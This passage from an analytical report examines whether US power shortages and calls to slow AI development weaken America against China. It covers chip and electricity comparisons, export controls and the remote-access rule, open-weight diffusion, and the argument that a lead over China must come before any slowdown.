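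Some investors expect spending to continue even if progress slows. Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund manager Global X, said the chief executives' agreement "does not really change the money being spent on chips, power and infrastructure" (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026, *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*). He thought slower progress would give companies more time to earn money from what they had already built. Global X sells technology funds, so it has an interest in that view.

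### Whether anyone cut an order

There is no public evidence that any company cancelled a chip order or a data centre because of the pauses or the calls for a slower pace. Chip stocks fell briefly in response in September, with the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index losing 6 percent in five days. *Chipmaker stocks will weather any AI slowdown*, an opinion column in The Business Times, noted no change in memory prices, which are a sign of how much equipment companies are buying.

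Nvidia's sales kept growing through both of OpenAI's pauses, but this is weak evidence about the pauses' effect because customers order chips months before delivery. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 20 percent from the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity are a better guide to what it expects. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion over the same three months, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia is unlikely to have signed those contracts if it expected its largest customers to stop expanding, though it could be wrong about them.

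Anthropic, whose chief executive called for a slower pace, also increased its compute spending again in the third quarter. The Financial Times reported the company's purchase of gas generators in November.

Analysts expect delays for other reasons. Chen (2026), in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging*, reported in November that companies might put off hundreds of billions of dollars of spending amid slow construction and shortages of power and permits. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the new American data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028 (ITWeb, *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*). The EIA has already cut its 2027 forecast for growth in Texas's electricity load, after the state halted new data centres.

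## Do these limits weaken the United States against China?

American delays help China only if China can add AI capacity faster in the meantime. It has enough electricity to do so but too few chips. At the end of 2025 China had about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and its factories can't yet make enough advanced chips or memory to catch up. American power shortages are therefore more likely to narrow the American lead than to end it before 2030. They could matter more in the 2030s, if Chinese chip makers catch up while American sites are still waiting for turbines and power lines.

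### Chips, electricity and spending

The rows on electricity, data centres and money below come from JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (May 2026). The chip row comes from Epoch AI, which found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about 14 million of 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips made up 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total, which implies that China had about 2 million.

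| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 14 million at five companies | about 2 million |
| Data-centre capacity of all kinds | 53.7 GW | 31.9 GW |
| Companies' spending on AI, 2025 | $490 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of the world's AI venture capital, 2025 | 75% | 5% |
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 4,670 TWh | 10,707 TWh |
| Growth in yearly generation since 2019 | 221 TWh | over 2,500 TWh |
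| New generating capacity expected by 2030 | roughly 600 GW | over 3,400 GW |
| Average power price, late 2025 | 18 cents per kWh | 8 cents per kWh |

All of China's AI chips provided 2 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than the 1.74 million that OpenAI used. Other estimates give China a similar or slightly larger share of the world total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 11 percent, measured in gigawatts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a smaller world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would make China's 2 million about 12 percent. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that China had 15 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and the United States about three-quarters.

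The newest figures for China count chips without adjusting for their computing power. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) cites an estimate by the market-research firm IDC that suppliers shipped 2.008 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44 percent from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. Huawei claims to have overtaken Nvidia, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, but it may be counting a later period or a different range of products.

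Many of these chips are much weaker than an H100. If the average chip had 0.3 to 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, the half-year's shipments would equal 0.6 million to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. World sales in that period were probably around 12 million H100-equivalents, so China's share of new computing power would be 5 to 13 percent. IDC expects shipments in China to rise 19 percent in 2026, while the computing power of chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. For China to keep its share, the average chip sold there would have to become about twice as powerful in a year.

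China's clearest advantage is its ability to build power plants and transmission lines. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND working paper (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), describes a 1,287-mile Chinese line built in under three years. A 732-mile American line from Wyoming to the Southwest took more than 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets Chinese construction time against American approval time. But China's government can order state-owned companies to pay for a line and make provinces buy the power, so its approvals are probably faster too.

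China is also moving some computing closer to its power plants. Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* describes "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to build data centres with a target of 80 percent clean energy by 2025. Kalra and colleagues point out that solar and wind farms have grown faster than the lines that carry their output, so the grid wastes some of it. Data centres near those farms could use some of that wasted power.

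The United States also needs Chinese equipment to expand its grid. Chinese manufacturers dominate the production of transformers, switchgear and batteries, according to JPMorganChase. *The Weakest Link*, a 2025 article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says China processed 99 percent of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023. Manufacturers use these metals in wind turbines and in the magnets of data-centre cooling systems. China restricted exports of critical minerals in 2025, so another trade dispute could lengthen American delays.

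### Converting solar and wind capacity into steady power

The forecast of 3,400 GW of new Chinese capacity is not directly comparable with the 118 GW that BloombergNEF expects all American data centres to reach in 2030. The Chinese figure is nameplate capacity, the most that the plants could produce at any moment, and much of it will be solar and wind. A data centre needs power at every hour, including windless nights.

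A plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its nameplate capacity. As an illustration, suppose three-quarters of the new Chinese capacity is solar with a capacity factor of 14 percent, and the rest is wind at 25 percent.

| | Nameplate capacity | Capacity factor | Average output | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2,550 GW | 14% | 357 GW | 3,130 TWh |
| Wind | 850 GW | 25% | 213 GW | 1,860 TWh |
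| Total | 3,400 GW | 17% | 570 GW | 4,990 TWh |

On these assumptions, the average output is about a sixth of the headline figure. Much of it would also come at the wrong time for a data centre. China can fill the gaps with its coal plants, which gives it steady power but not the clean energy that planners want.

The ratio of nearly six to one between Chinese and US capacity additions may still be roughly right, because the United States is also adding a lot of solar and wind. But it is a mistake to compare Chinese nameplate capacity with firm US demand.

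Energy generated is a better measure. China's generation has grown by over 2,500 TWh since 2019, or more than 400 TWh a year, equivalent to about 48 GW running continuously. American generation grew by about 37 TWh a year, or 4 GW. In Berkeley Lab's reference case, American data centres will need 457 TWh more in 2030 than they used in 2024. China adds nearly that much generation every year. Chinese factories and households use most of the added electricity, but diverting a small part of it would power a large AI industry.

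### How much extra electricity weaker chips need

Some analysts argue that China can use its abundant power to make up for weaker chips. Huawei, for example, connects hundreds of its Ascend chips into a single system. On paper these systems come close to the computing performance of the best hardware, but they use more power for the same work, according to JPMorganChase.

The five frontier labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, each H100-equivalent needs about 0.8 kilowatts of site load. The table shows how much electricity China would need for the same compute if its chips used 2.5 or 4 times as much power as Blackwell. These multiples are assumptions, and the true multiple depends on the chip and the task.

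| Power needed for the same compute | Site load | Electricity at full load for a year | Share of China's 2025 generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Blackwell | 4.9 GW | 43 TWh | 0.4% |
| 2.5 times as much | 12.2 GW | 107 TWh | 1.0% |
| 4 times as much | 19.5 GW | 171 TWh | 1.6% |

The less efficient chips would need an extra 64 to 128 TWh a year, and China adds that much annual generation every two to four months. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost $5 billion to $10 billion a year, which is affordable because the same compute would rent for over $100 billion a year at $2 per H100-hour. The same inefficiency would be a serious problem in the United States, where a single gigawatt site can wait years for a grid connection.

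The argument is therefore right about power, but it depends on China being able to get the chips. Matching a few strong chips takes many weak ones linked together, and China is short of chips.

### Why chips limit China more than power does

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026 that spare electricity doesn't translate into better models for China, because the volume of advanced chips and memory limits its computing. She concedes that cheap power helps China run inefficient chips.

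Shipment figures support her view. Suppliers other than Nvidia shipped about 1.33 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. If each chip did half the work of an H100, these suppliers would need more than four and a half years at that pace to supply as much computing power as the frontier labs had at the end of 2025. Huawei's chief, Eric Xu, has acknowledged that the company can't make enough chips to meet demand in China, according to ServerNews.

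Chinese suppliers are held back in two manufacturing steps, printing circuits and making high-bandwidth memory. They can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so they print in several passes with older machines, which costs more and yields fewer working chips. J.P. Morgan's analysts expect no Chinese lithography maker to threaten ASML, the Dutch market leader, for at least a decade. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, although CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, has reportedly begun early production runs. Huawei uses memory of its own design and doesn't name the manufacturer.

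China also seems to have data centres without enough good chips to fill them. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80 percent of China's data centres may be idle and attributes this to the country's limited ability to produce advanced AI servers. The figure comes from a March 2025 news article, and some sites may be idle because investors built them in the wrong places. Still, idle data centres would be hard to explain if power were China's main shortage.

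Qian's other replies on electricity are weaker. She notes that China generates less electricity per person than the United States, about 7,600 kilowatt-hours versus 13,500, and that industry uses almost two-thirds of Chinese power. These facts correct the impression that China has twice as much electricity to spare. But a developer needs to know how much new load the grid can take, and China's rapid growth suggests it can take a lot.

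The price of electricity gives China little advantage. JPMorganChase says power can make up as much as 40 percent of a data centre's operating costs, but those exclude chip purchases. Suppose a 1 GW site uses 7 TWh a year and holds $25 billion of equipment that lasts five years. Electricity would cost $560 million a year at China's average price and $1.26 billion at the American average, compared with $5 billion a year for the equipment. The American average of 18 cents per kWh is probably a household price. In Dallas–Fort Worth, a major data-centre region, power costs 6 to 8 cents, no more than in Beijing or Shanghai.

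In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the United States has 75 percent of AI compute and China has 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. If power shortages kept a third of American chips out of service, that ratio would fall to a little over three to one. The real loss would probably be smaller, since developers could install some of those chips in the Gulf or other countries.

China's share could also grow. Europe 2031 assumes a modest increase to around 15 percent by 2031, but that figure is not an estimate of what Chinese factories can produce. China already has the electricity to run more chips. If CXMT masters high-bandwidth memory and Chinese chip makers get more out of older lithography machines, China could expand faster than the United States, just when BloombergNEF expects energy to hold back American sites.

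### What export controls change

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The Trump administration later loosened them and, at the end of 2025, agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a strong but older chip, to China. Few H200s have arrived there. Sales of the chip to the region made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter when they began, according to ServerNews. By then the Chinese government was pushing companies towards Chinese chips, and it requires them to seek approval before importing Nvidia's.

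Smuggling has weakened the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the median estimate, China would have had about 7 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 without smuggling, instead of 10 percent.

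Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of this gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule stops companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

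A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) uses the same conversion.

At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 230 days to repeat the training of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and more than 50 years to repeat Grok 4's. The limit allows fine-tuning and small experiments but blocks frontier training. It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company might rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. Chips split up this way would be better suited to serving customers than to one large training run.

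The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore still build data centres in Malaysia when it can't get power at home.

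Export controls may not explain the whole gap in compute. Chinese companies spent a fifth as much on AI as American ones in 2025, and China had about a fifth of America's share of chip clusters that May. At that level of spending, Chinese developers might have had far fewer chips even without the controls. But they might have spent more if they could have bought Nvidia's best chips, so the controls could explain part of the spending gap too.

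Controls also seem to have pushed Chinese developers towards open models and methods that use less compute. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers "forked" software projects related to language models, which means copying them to modify. Around major American policy announcements, forks rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them more efficiently.

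These are associations, and the increase in forks is about one extra copy of a project every seven weeks. Chinese interest in language models also surged after ChatGPT launched, less than two months after the first controls. But Chinese models' performance is consistent with a shift towards efficiency. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so a country with a fifth of America's compute is about 16 months behind on that measure. China's best open-weight models trail by only four to seven months on most tests. Better methods and distillation probably account for much of the difference, and chip controls don't directly prevent either.

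American power shortages could make the export controls harder to maintain. If American sites couldn't take all the chips Nvidia can supply, Nvidia would want to sell the rest elsewhere, and Chinese companies would have the electricity to run them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly complained that the controls had forced the company to give up China's $50 billion AI chip market to Huawei.

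### Leading at the frontier or spreading AI

JPMorganChase describes the US government as betting that having the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage. It says the Chinese government puts more weight on getting cheap, adequate models into factories, offices and government, and into other countries' digital systems.

Anthropic's Mythos is the best argument for the US push toward closed frontier AI. The model found software vulnerabilities that the best human experts and earlier AI systems had missed. With a six-month lead on such a model, a government can repair its own systems, or break into its rivals' systems, before they can respond. That makes a short lead very valuable, even if everyone has the same ability a year later.

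The case for spreading AI rests on economic history. During the Industrial Revolution and other periods of rapid change, countries that adopted new tools widely sometimes gained more than the countries that invented them. A Chinese model that is 90 percent as capable and much cheaper can reach many more companies. American companies already use many Chinese open-weight models, and worldwide downloads of Chinese and American models became equal in 2025, by one estimate cited by the bank.

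However, spreading AI also takes chips. Serving millions of users over a model's lifetime can use more computing than training it, as JPMorganChase notes, so China's chip shortage limits AI adoption at home. Open weights help Chinese models spread abroad despite the shortage. When an American company runs an Alibaba model on its own servers, it uses American chips and electricity. Most of the productivity gain goes to the American company, while China gains influence over technical standards and attracts more developers to its models.

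Openness can only do so much to encourage adoption. Businesses may avoid models whose origin or security they don't trust, and a closed developer can offer guarantees and take responsibility when something fails. Jin and colleagues found that American patents almost never mention Chinese models, although researchers at American companies refer to them in published papers. Companies may be using the models but avoiding mention of them in legal documents, so patents probably understate their use.

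The two views imply different uses of American capacity. If a short lead at the frontier decides the contest, closed developers should get power first and use most of their chips for research. But that doesn't justify giving priority to every new data centre, because the four leading closed developers probably used less than a third of American data-centre electricity at the end of 2026.

If adoption decides the competition with China, the same power would help the United States more by serving users than by supporting research. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 11 GW between them and used 60 percent for research and 40 percent for inference, reversing the split would raise the capacity available to users from 4.4 GW to 6.6 GW without a new power plant. Neither company would do this alone, since it would risk falling behind the other. A government that considered adoption decisive would also put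 more weight on open-weight models and on smaller sites near existing grid capacity.

Public consent matters under both views. In a Gallup survey that JPMorganChase cites, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. If households believe they are paying for the contest with China through their electricity bills, politicians may block sites and restrict AI more generally.

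### The China argument against slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China. If they slow further, he expects projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. He therefore wants the largest possible lead, so that democracies can slow down more.

People Qian met in Washington told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, no one had a clear answer. She concludes that the demand to get ahead first could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. One way to extend the lead is to have American AI speed up its own development, which would defeat the purpose of slowing down.

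In her view, the fear persists because people confuse frontier ability with other Chinese strengths, which they often overstate. Some point to prominent researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Others point to China's huge supply of data, but AI developers in both countries pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet data. Post-training, which needs specialised data, is also becoming more important. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent by late 2026.

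Her argument doesn't remove Amodei's concern, because the measured lead is short. If American developers are six months ahead and work at half speed for a year, they make six months of normal progress. The effect on their lead depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work.

| Chinese pace during the American slowdown | American lead after a year |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | none |
| Three-quarters of normal | 3 months |
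| Half of normal | 6 months |

If Chinese developers make most of their progress independently, a year of American development at half speed would use up the US lead. If they depend heavily on distilling American models and copying published methods, they would slow down too, and much of the lead would remain. The evidence on distillation is too limited to show which case is closer to the truth.

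Electricity has little effect on this calculation, because a one-year American slowdown would end before China could make enough chips to turn its spare power into much more computing.
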